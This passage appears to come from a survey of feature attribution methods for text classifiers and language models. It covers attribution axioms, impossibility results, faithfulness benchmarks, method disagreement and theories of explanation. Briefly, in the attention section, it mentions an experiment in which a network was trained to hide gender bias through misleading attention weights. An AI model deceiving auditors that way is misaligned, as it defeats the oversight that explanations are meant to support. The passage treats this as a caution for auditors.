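| Sensitivity | If the text differs from the baseline only in word i, and the model's score differs too, word i gets a nonzero score. | $F(x) \neq F(x') \Rightarrow \phi_i(F) \neq 0$ |
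| Dummy | A word that never affects the model's score gets zero. | $\partial F/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere $\Rightarrow \phi_i(F) = 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two models that give the same output for every input get the same scores. | $F = G$ everywhere $\Rightarrow \phi(F) = \phi(G)$ |
| Symmetry | If swapping words i and j never changes the model's score, and they have equal values in the text and in the baseline, they get equal scores. | $\phi_i(F) = \phi_j(F)$ |
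| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. | $\phi(aF + bG) = a\,\phi(F) + b\,\phi(G)$ |

Completeness implies sensitivity, because a word that is the only difference from the baseline must receive the whole change in the score.

Some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation break implementation invariance. Suppose two networks compute the two-word score, −n − 2b + 4nb, but the first uses "not" as the attention weight in the product and the second uses "bad". CP-LRP, one of these forms, credits the content but not the weight, so it scores "not" and "bad" at −1 and 2 in the first network and at 3 and −2 in the second, although their outputs are the same for every input.

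However, two networks can reach the same output in different ways, and a method that satisfies implementation invariance can't show that difference, even when it matters for faithfulness.

The next table shows which methods satisfy which axioms. The LIME column assumes a very large number of altered copies and no penalty on complicated formulas.

| Axiom | Saliency | Integrated gradients | LIME | Shapley values |
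|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | no | yes | only with suitable weights | yes |
| Sensitivity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dummy | yes | yes | not always | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | only if it keeps the sign | yes | yes | yes |

Most of these entries agree with a larger table by Sarpong and Commey. Sarpong and Commey do not credit saliency or LIME with symmetry, but both have it under the assumptions here, because interchangeable inputs with equal values have equal gradients and LIME deletes every word with the same probability. LIME fails completeness in the two-word model. When the empty text counted half as much as the others, the slopes were 1.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

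### What makes Shapley values unique

Attribution can be treated as dividing a score among words, given a function that scores every set of words and gives the empty set zero. Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one way of dividing the full set's score satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity.

The proof uses simple models that output 1 if a text contains every word in some set T, and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives words outside T zero. Words inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each an equal share of the 1. Any function v can be written as a weighted sum of these models in exactly one way, so linearity determines the attributions for v. The two-word score is such a sum. Each word gets its own weight plus half of the 4, so "not" gets −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" gets −2 + 2 = 0.

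Lundberg and Lee derived the same scores from different axioms. The most important axiom, consistency, requires that a word's score not fall when the model changes so that the word adds at least as much as before to every set of other words.

Both theorems take v as given, so they do not define what it means for a word to be absent, and each rule for removing words has its own uniquely correct attributions. Instead of deleting words, one can average the model's score over all texts that contain the remaining ones. Suppose half of all texts contain both "not" and "bad", and half contain neither. Every text with one of the words then also has the other, so the average score is 1 for each word alone, the same as for the pair. With no words known, the average is 0.5. Measured from that average, the Shapley values are 0.25 for each word, whereas deletion gave 1 and 0.

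Averaging also weakens the dummy axiom. A word that the model ignores can get credit because it tends to appear alongside words that the model uses. Sarpong and Commey cite a count of four versions of Shapley values used to explain models, and recommend that authors always name the one they use.

### What makes integrated gradients unique

Integrated gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the text. Other paths give the same total but divide it differently among the words. In the two-word model, adding "not" first and then "bad" gives −1 for "not" and 2 for "bad", instead of 1 and 0.

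Two uniqueness claims that Sundararajan and colleagues made in 2017 do not hold as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gave counterexamples. The second is that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. Before that paper appeared, Lerma and Lucas had found others that do. Their methods follow the straight line from baseline to input whenever two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, the only case that symmetry covers, and bend in other cases.

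Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, replaced these claims with correct ones. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They use several additional axioms:

- **Positivity:** if moving inputs from the baseline towards their values in the text never lowers the model's score, no input gets a negative score.
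- **Unit invariance:** changing the units of an input, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores.
- **Proportionality:** if the model depends only on the sum of its inputs, and the baseline is zero, each input's score is proportional to its value.
- **Symmetric monotonicity:** if the model's score rises at least as fast with one input as with another, everywhere between the baseline and the text, that input's score per unit of movement is at least as large.

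Each row of the next table gives a set of premises that only integrated gradients satisfies.

| Methods under consideration | Premises |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow a single path without doubling back | symmetry, unit invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, positivity, unit invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
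| All methods with a baseline, for smooth models | a fixed way of dividing products of powers, and a continuity condition |

The last row shows most clearly how integrated gradients differs from Shapley values. Suppose the score is the product of $x_1^{100}$ and $x_2$, with a baseline of zero. Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two inputs. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the credit, because it divides credit in proportion to how many times each input appears in the product. In the two-word model, each word appears once in the product 4nb, so the two methods agreed.

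These results are only as convincing as their premises. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs among investors than for explaining models. Unit invariance makes sense for temperatures, but a single number in a word's embedding has no unit and usually no meaning, so the requirement is hard to justify there. All four results also identify a way to divide the difference from a given baseline, but they don't establish whether that baseline should be zeros, padding or a mask token.

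### Scores that cannot predict a small change

Even a method that satisfies all these axioms may not answer a user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether people can use scores from such methods to work out how a model responds when one feature changes slightly, such as whether its output rises, falls or stays the same.

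Call the two possible answers A and B. The user sees only the scores and must choose. Let $p_A$ be the probability of a correct choice on the hardest model for which A is true, and $p_B$ the same for B. The theorem is

$$p_A + p_B \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering A gives 1 + 0. No way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem needs three conditions:

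- The method satisfies completeness and a limited form of linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify, but LIME and plain gradients do not.
- The feature can vary continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of small changes in question.
- The possible models include functions that behave in either way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can represent these.

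The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Completeness then requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. We can't infer from either output how the model behaves just beyond the input. The table gives four models, each with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
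| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Three of the models have an attribution of 1, but a small increase in x raises the output of one, lowers that of another and leaves that of the third unchanged. The model in the last row equals x near the input, yet its attribution is 0.

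Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, they can build a model that has both. They change the function far from the input until its output at the baseline gives the required attribution. Linearity lets them do this one feature at a time. They then take two models with opposite behaviour and the same attribution. A user who relies on the attribution must answer A with the same probability, q, for both models. A is correct for only one of them, so the user's chances of being right are q for that model and 1 − q for the other.

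This worst-case result means that one can't tell from the scores alone whether they mislead for a given model, not that they mislead for every model. To see how often errors occur in less extreme cases, the researchers studied simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ chosen at random. For certain baselines, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. The researchers also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. None of the experiments used text.

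The theorem shows that satisfying both of its axioms, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, is not enough to answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once.

### Ways round the theorem

Using a simpler model can avoid this problem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. But it has to be very simple, because even the curves above cause errors.

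Gradients correctly describe how a model responds to a small enough change in its input. In the table, the gradients at the input are 1, −1, 0 and 1, which are correct for all four models. How small the change must be depends on the model, and the gradient guarantees nothing about larger changes.

The most reliable solution is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, with enough runs, a user can answer the question with as little error as they like, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs needed can be large. In their example, a user wants to know whether changes of 5 percent in ten features can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

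### From numbers to words

The theorem is about features that vary continuously, such as income. A word is either in a text or not, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover deletions, but the same problem arises with them. For the text "not bad", Shapley values and integrated gradients both give "not" a score of 1 and "bad" a score of 0 for all three models below.

| Model | Score for "not bad" | Score without "bad" | Effect of deleting "bad" |
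|---|---|---|---|
| −n − 2b + 4nb | 1 | −1 | falls by 2 |
| n | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3n + 2b − 4nb | 1 | 3 | rises by 2 |

The word scores can't tell these models apart, but a single extra run without "bad", as in occlusion, can.

A method can satisfy implementation invariance and still give different attributions for two models that score every text the same. Suppose the two-word model had 4n²b in place of 4nb. Both n and b are always 0 or 1 in a text, so every text would get the same score as before, and the Shapley values would still be 1 and 0. Integrated gradients follows a path through values between 0 and 1, so its attributions would change to about 1.67 for "not" and −0.67 for "bad", and a reader would see "bad" turn from colourless to red. The axiom allows this because it only covers models that agree at every point, including points that correspond to no text.

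### Reporting the choices behind a score

In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They trace the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, how to generate altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. If two methods make different choices, we may learn nothing about the model from their disagreement.

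They propose that anyone who publishes attribution scores should report ten items. The list might look like this for integrated gradients on "not bad".

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and the output explained | the two-word model's score |
| Units and display | words, with signs kept |
| Baseline | a text with neither word |
| Meaning of absence, or how inputs are altered | an absent word has the value 0 |
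| Path or sampling design | straight path, 100 points |
| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | all six in the table above |
| Approximation error and random seeds | total of 1.04 instead of 1 |
| Sanity check: do the scores depend on what the model learned? | without the joint term, they change to −1 and −2 |
| A measure of faithfulness or stability | deleting "bad" lowers the score by 2, but its attribution is about 0 |
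| Known ways the method can fail here | opposite effects of one word can cancel |

A reader who saw the last two items would not conclude that the model had ignored "bad". But the checklist doesn't show which baseline or removal rule is right, and most people who see coloured words in a product will never see such a list. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with a credit-risk model and an image classifier. They don't recommend any attribution method for large language models, because researchers haven't settled which output to explain, whether to score tokens, sentences or documents, and how to credit worked examples in a prompt.

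## Tests of whether the scores match the model

Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes a measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct scores for a real network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays, so that a network learns to use the stamp instead of the image. Developers who knew about the stamp could test the network with and without it. They need attribution scores for the patterns they don't know about, and for those they have no correct scores to compare against. Human highlights can't replace the correct scores, because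 matching them shows only that an explanation is plausible.

To test whether the scores match the model, some researchers remove the words with the highest scores and check how the model's output changes. Others plant a rule in the training data so that they know in advance which words should get high scores.

### Erasing the top-scored words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two scores that many later studies use. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for text x, and let r be the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

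$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the top-scoring words lowers the model's confidence. Sufficiency is low if those words alone are enough to keep the prediction.

For example, the logistic function, the usual last step of a two-class classifier, turns the two-word model's scores into probabilities of "positive": 0.73 for "not bad", 0.27 for "not", 0.12 for "bad" and 0.50 for a text with neither word.

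| Top words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| "bad" | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| both | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

"Not" does better than "bad" on both measures, consistent with its higher integrated gradients score. But an explanation made up of both words, surely the best one for this model, has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three, because removing both words leaves a neutral text, while removing only "not" leaves a negative one. Comprehensiveness measures how far a deletion lowers the probability of the model's original prediction, and a deletion can lower it by changing the meaning of the words that remain.

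DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME on seven datasets, averaging each score over several cut-offs between the top 1 percent and the top 50 percent of tokens. The table shows the results for two of the datasets, including those from ranking the tokens at random.

| Ranking | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Fact-checking: comprehensiveness | Fact-checking: sufficiency |
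|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME had the best result on both measures for six of the seven datasets. In fact-checking, attention was hardly better than a random order. But the test suits LIME, because LIME and the test both measure the effect of removing words. LIME did less well at matching the words that people had marked in the film reviews, where it was only slightly better than random and attention did best.

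The probability can also fall because the altered text is unlike anything the model saw in training, a problem that also affects LIME's copies. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect, though only on images. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original fall came from the images being unlike the first network's training data.

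Nobody knows how much of a typical comprehensiveness score for text is due to this. Sufficiency is probably affected more. The film reviews in *ERASER* average 774 tokens, so keeping the top 1 percent leaves about eight scattered words.

### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It ranks the features of every training and test example, replaces the top-ranked ones with an uninformative value, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. If the scores identify the features that matter, accuracy should fall further than after random replacement. On images, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random replacement.

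A good explanation can fail this test when the data are redundant. Take the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" scores highest and the test masks it, a new model can learn to use "liked", and accuracy stays high. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the scores after each round of masking. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top, so the next round masks it too.

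They applied this version to eight datasets and two networks: RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Their summary measure is 0 if masking the top words hurts performance no more than masking random ones, and 100 if the first round of masking hurts it as much as masking everything. The table shows results for four of the datasets. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and bAbI-3 consists of artificial stories with questions.

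| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Review sentences (SST) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

On SNLI, integrated gradients did best of all the methods for RoBERTa but worse than random for the LSTM. With RoBERTa, it was the best method for film reviews and the worst for the artificial stories. It took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues used a baseline of zeros, and a different baseline might have changed these results.

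Some of the negative figures may come from the test itself. Suppose the scores correctly mark "bad" as evidence for a negative label, and the test masks it in all the negative reviews. The word then remains only in positive reviews, so the new model can learn that it means "positive". Madsen and colleagues call this class leakage. Class leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

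Another difficulty is that retraining produces a different model. Zhou and colleagues describe a network that relies on one feature when another would have worked equally well. If the first is removed, the retrained network uses the second with no loss of accuracy, so the test rejects a correct explanation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; latest version at a 2026 workshop) also reports that ROAR favours blurry attribution maps. It isn't clear whether this bias has an equivalent in text.

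Retraining a large language model for every method and every level of masking is rarely practical. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) instead proposes fine-tuning a model once on partly masked text, so that masks are no longer unusual input. Researchers can then erase words and test that same model without retraining, after checking that each masked text still resembles the training data. This solves the problem for models that people are willing to fine-tune this way, but it doesn't help with a model already in use.

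### Planting a rule

To create an answer key, Zhou and colleagues changed the data so that only certain words could predict the label. They took 12,000 beer reviews and labeled each one at random, which made the original text useless for prediction. Then they changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention learned to classify these reviews with over 97 percent accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles.

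Articles such as "a" and "the" made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3 percent. A reader could not have told from the attention weights that the articles alone determined the model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues tested gradients, LIME and SHAP only on images, where none of them consistently assigned nearly all of the credit to the altered region.

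Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested these kinds of scores on text. They enlarged three real datasets by 20 percent with examples in which invented tokens determined the label. There were three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** one marker means "positive" and another means "negative".
- **Token in context:** a marker counts only if a third token is also present.
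- **Ordered pair:** both markers appear, and the one that comes first gives the label.

Real classifiers learn rules like the last two. For example, BERT models trained on film reviews have learned to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review, although "3" alone is uninformative. For these two rules, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so the models saw cases where the token did not predict the label.

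Bastings and colleagues checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts with markers, models trained on the extended data scored close to 100 percent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent, no better than guessing. The researchers then measured how many of the deciding tokens each method ranked at the top, counting only the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. The table summarises the results for the nine combinations of dataset and rule. The integrated gradients results use the better baseline for each network (zeros for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT), and the LIME results use 3,000 altered copies.

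| Method | LSTM: average | LSTM: lowest | BERT: average | BERT: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The gradient norm, the simplest of the four methods, found nearly every marker in BERT but was the worst method for the LSTM. When a rule in the LSTM involved two tokens, it usually found one and missed the other. In one dataset of online comments, a reader would have had to check 26 tokens on average to see both.

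Small implementation choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of a token's gradient instead of its norm cut precision on BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study found single-token rules only 12 to 13 percent of the time. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients on BERT did exactly as well as gradient times input in all nine cases, so integrating along the path from the baseline to the input did not improve the results.

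Planted rules provide the strongest evidence of the three designs, because a method that misses the deciding word is plainly wrong. Success is harder to generalise from, because the rules used new tokens and always gave the right label. A method that finds such tokens may still miss a weak pattern the model has learned across many ordinary words. Madsen and colleagues add that a model may behave quite differently on texts with and without a planted rule. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

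### How far the methods disagree

If the best method depends on the network, different methods must often produce different scores for the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues show that, for one film review classified by BERT, gradient norm ranks the name "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients ranks it in the middle. A developer checking whether the classifier favours certain names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

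For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all ignored differences in the size of the scores, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are not on the same scale.

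Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) on an LSTM that sorted news texts by topic. They looked at the 11 words that each method ranked highest, a quarter of the average text. Plain gradients and gradient times input, one of the pairs that agreed best, shared about seven of these words (an overlap of 0.61). Two random selections would share about three. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank in both lists.

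They also computed rank correlations over all the words, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LIME's correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. At a correlation of 0.4, two methods agree about 64 percent of the time on which of two randomly chosen words matters more. At 0.2, they agree about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

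Rank correlation slightly exaggerates how much methods disagree in practice, because it counts the order of words that every method scores as unimportant. Overlap among the top words is closer to what a user sees. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they can correctly measure different things, as occlusion and Shapley values do in the two-word model. Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness when the methods are closely related, as the gradient methods are. Few users know how to choose between two different lists. In 86 percent of responses about resolving disagreements, participants in an online study by Krishna and colleagues either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to having no idea.

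### The dispute about attention

Attention weights became popular as explanations because the model already computes them. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that these explanations were unreliable. According to Madsen and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They also showed that one could drastically change a trained network's attention weights without changing its prediction. If two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither seems to explain it.

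Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that altering the weights by hand can produce combinations that no input would cause. When they trained networks to produce different weights, they could not change the weights much without affecting performance. Pruthi and colleagues later did so in the experiment with hidden gender bias described earlier. Madsen and colleagues consider that experiment irrelevant to ordinary models, because training a network to deceive makes it a different network. The experiment does show that an auditor can't rely on a supplier's attention weights without checking them.

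The correlation argument is also weaker now, because gradients and leave-one-out scores can't be treated as ground truth and often disagree with each other too.

Later tests of attention have had mixed results. It did worse than gradients and LIME on comprehensiveness in *ERASER*, was among the best methods for the LSTM on most datasets in the retraining test, and failed almost completely on the beer reviews. This may be partly because an LSTM's attention applies to internal states, each of which mixes in information from the surrounding words. The weight on "beer" can therefore reflect the "the" in front of it. An attention weight is part of the model's computation, but it is often wrong to read it as the importance of the word at that position.

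### Tests on large language models

These results come from small classifiers, most of which are now obsolete. The planted-rule idea can be adapted to current models by putting a fact in the prompt that the model could not have got elsewhere. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* does this with five language models and four datasets. In one example, a model knows that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but a passage in the prompt puts it in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", that passage should get high scores. In a harder version, a second passage puts the club in Calgary, and the scores should show which of the two passages the model followed. The researchers kept only cases in which the passage contradicted what the model would have said without it.

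They compared word-by-word ablation (a form of occlusion), integrated gradients, attention and a new method called MechLight. A model computes its attention weights in separate units called attention heads. MechLight finds the heads most responsible for using the prompt and turns their weights into highlights. It did best across all the types of prompt. Integrated gradients and attention were so inaccurate for most types that the researchers call them useless for this purpose.

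Every method got worse as the passages got longer. With two passages, every method was also biased towards one position. Ablation and integrated gradients tended to score the passage nearer the question higher, while attention and MechLight scored the earlier one higher. If someone uses these methods to check which of two retrieved articles a chatbot relied on, the result could therefore depend partly on the order of the articles.

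The failures are more informative than the successes. Simply searching the prompt for the answer would find the word "Ankara", so a method that can't find it has little to offer. But a method that passes may be doing little more than such a search. The test for single words also counts only the answer word as correct, although the model must also have used the club's name to connect the passage with the question.

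Word scores are generally poor at showing whether a model matched a name across two texts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Separate scores for the two occurrences don't show that the model connected them, but a score for the pair could.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, tested whether such scores explain more. They compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases (spans) on SNLI and a fact-checking dataset, allowing each format the same number of words. Two datasets, two models and three ways of computing the scores gave 12 comparisons.

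| Test | Best format |
|---|---|
| Removing the top words changes the prediction | tokens in 7 of 12, token pairs in 5 |
| The top words alone preserve the prediction | span pairs in 7 of 12, tokens in 3 |
| A second network can predict the model's output | span pairs in 9 of 12 |

Span pairs also matched human annotations better than single tokens, which often did worse than random selections. However, span pairs did poorly when the test removed the top words, because whole phrases include words that make the explanation readable but that the model doesn't need.

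This comparison used only BERT and BART, which are both small. Sun and colleagues left out larger models because they would have needed too much computation. SPEX's advantage over additive methods on long inputs also suggests that interactions are worth including, but that test measured how well it predicted the effects of deletions, which SPEX is built to do.

### Choosing a method, and what a reader would see

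No method does best on all of these tasks. Integrated gradients has the strongest theoretical support of the methods tested, but its results range from excellent to worse than random. LIME has been the most consistent on small classifiers, but the test with Ankara and Calgary didn't include it or SHAP. The evidence that MechLight outperforms the other methods comes from a single set of experiments on one kind of question.

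Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method themselves instead of relying on a general ranking. Before explaining a real model, a developer trains a similar one that has to use a known feature and checks that the method finds it. For a classifier, this takes an afternoon of fine-tuning. For a large language model supplied by someone else, the closest equivalent is to put a false fact in the prompt and check whether it gets high scores.

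Even a perfect result on these tests would not show that a person could use the explanation. In the simulation test by Sun and colleagues, a network learned to predict another network's output from the highlights, and no people took part. They cite earlier work in which such simulated results correlated with those of people, but a network can use patterns in the scores that a reader would never notice. In the shortcut tests, a method gets full marks for the ordered-pair rule if it ranks both markers at the top, but the highlighting does not show the reader that the order of the markers decides the label.

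## The claim that people need causes, not statistics

A list of scores can match a model perfectly and still leave a reader's "why" question unanswered. Critics of feature attribution think this is the usual result. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People find statistical relations unsatisfying as answers to "why" questions.
2. Attribution scores are statistical relations.
3. Therefore, attribution scores satisfy people less than causal explanations would.

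The first premise is a claim about people, so the evidence for it has to come from psychology and from examples that most people would judge the same way. The second is a technical claim about the methods. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that causal explanations would satisfy people better.

### Red balls and exam marks

Miller (2018) presented the first premise to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller concluded that a statistical generalisation does not satisfy people who ask why something happened unless they also get a causal explanation of the generalisation.

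Suppose someone takes a ball from a bag that holds only red balls and asks, "Why is this ball red?" The answer "Because someone painted it red" explains the ball's colour. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is also true, but it doesn't explain why this one is red. Miller takes the example from John and Susan Josephson's 1994 book *Abductive Inference*.

The other example is Miller's own. A student who got only 50 percent in an exam asks the teacher why. Hearing that most students scored around 50 percent will not satisfy the student. Hearing why most students scored so low would be better, and hearing what led to the student's own mark would be better still.

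Miller also reports an exception. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a good answer to "Why did a red ball come out of the bag?", since the contents of the bag guarantee that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may infer that all elephants are grey, because that best explains what they have seen. The generalisation explains the observations, but not why elephants are grey.

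### What the experiments tested

These are thought experiments. In making the claim, Miller cites no study that compared people's reactions to a statistic and to a cause as answers to the same "why" question. The psychological research in the review bears on the premise less directly than such a study would.

The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain behaviour by noticing what varies with it, much as a statistician would. Later experiments revealed many problems with this model, and Hilton and Slugoski argued that people instead pick out whatever was abnormal. When people ask why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, "faulty seals" is a better answer than "oxygen in the atmosphere", although the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals were only a likely one. Statistics still play a part in this account, because faulty seals are abnormal only if most shuttles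 launch with sound ones.

Other experiments tested whether people prefer the most probable explanation. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to three separate ones. Lombrozo ran similar experiments in which some participants learned how common each illness was. They still favoured the single cause, even when a combination of illnesses was more probable, but less strongly than participants who weren't given those figures. The preference weakened again when Lombrozo stated the probability of having both illnesses at once. So probabilities influenced people, especially when they didn't have to work them out. But every explanation participants could choose was a cause, so these results don't show how people react to a statistic offered as an explanation.

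The closest evidence comes from Prasada and Dillingham, who distinguished the features a thing has because of its kind from those that things of that kind merely tend to have. A queen bee has a stinger because it is a bee, but almost every domesticated queen has a painted mark because a beekeeper wanted to find it easily. Their participants thought that a thing's kind explained features like the stinger better than features like the mark.

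This supports the premise, since a strong correlation alone made a poor explanation. But it also limits the premise, because people accepted "It has a stinger because it's a bee", which describes no mechanism. Lavin (2019) similarly defines a feature as normal for a kind if and only if belonging to that kind explains why an individual has it. People seem to accept a generalisation as an answer when they think it reflects what a thing *is*.

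### Contrast, selection and conversation

Miller also argues that explanations are contrastive, selective and conversational. These claims do not depend on his claim about statistics, and they count against some causal explanations too.

A contrastive explanation says why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed. It is a bad answer if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Being hot is a cause in both cases, so naming a cause isn't enough to make an explanation good. Philosophers disagree about whether every "why" question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think some questions come from plain curiosity and have none.

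The foil also affects whether a statistic helps. Miller's student could have had any of these questions in mind:

| The student's question | Does "most of the class scored about 50" help? |
|---|---|
| Why did I get 50 when I got 80 last time? | Yes, it suggests that this exam was harder. |
| Why did I get 50 when my friend got 80? | No, they both took the same exam. |
| Why did I get 50 and not 60? | No, it doesn't show where the marks were lost. |

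In the first case the statistic helps because it makes one cause, a hard exam, more likely and others, such as too little revision, less likely. Miller's example is convincing only if the student is asking something like the second or third question.

Explanations are selective because events have far more causes than people want to hear. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, and Hilton's diagram of the story has over 20 events and 30 causes. People asked to explain such an accident name one or two causes. Miller therefore distinguishes causal attribution (identifying causes) from explanation. Listing a chain of causes is only attribution, and Miller doubts that ordinary users of an AI system could interpret such a chain, no matter how it was presented.

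Extra information can do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up study, this effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts were selected at random, which suggests that people normally assume they are told things for a reason. A reader who sees faint colours on fifty unimportant words might also assume they are there for a reason. But a complete causal account of the network would be much worse, since it would have to cover millions of computations.

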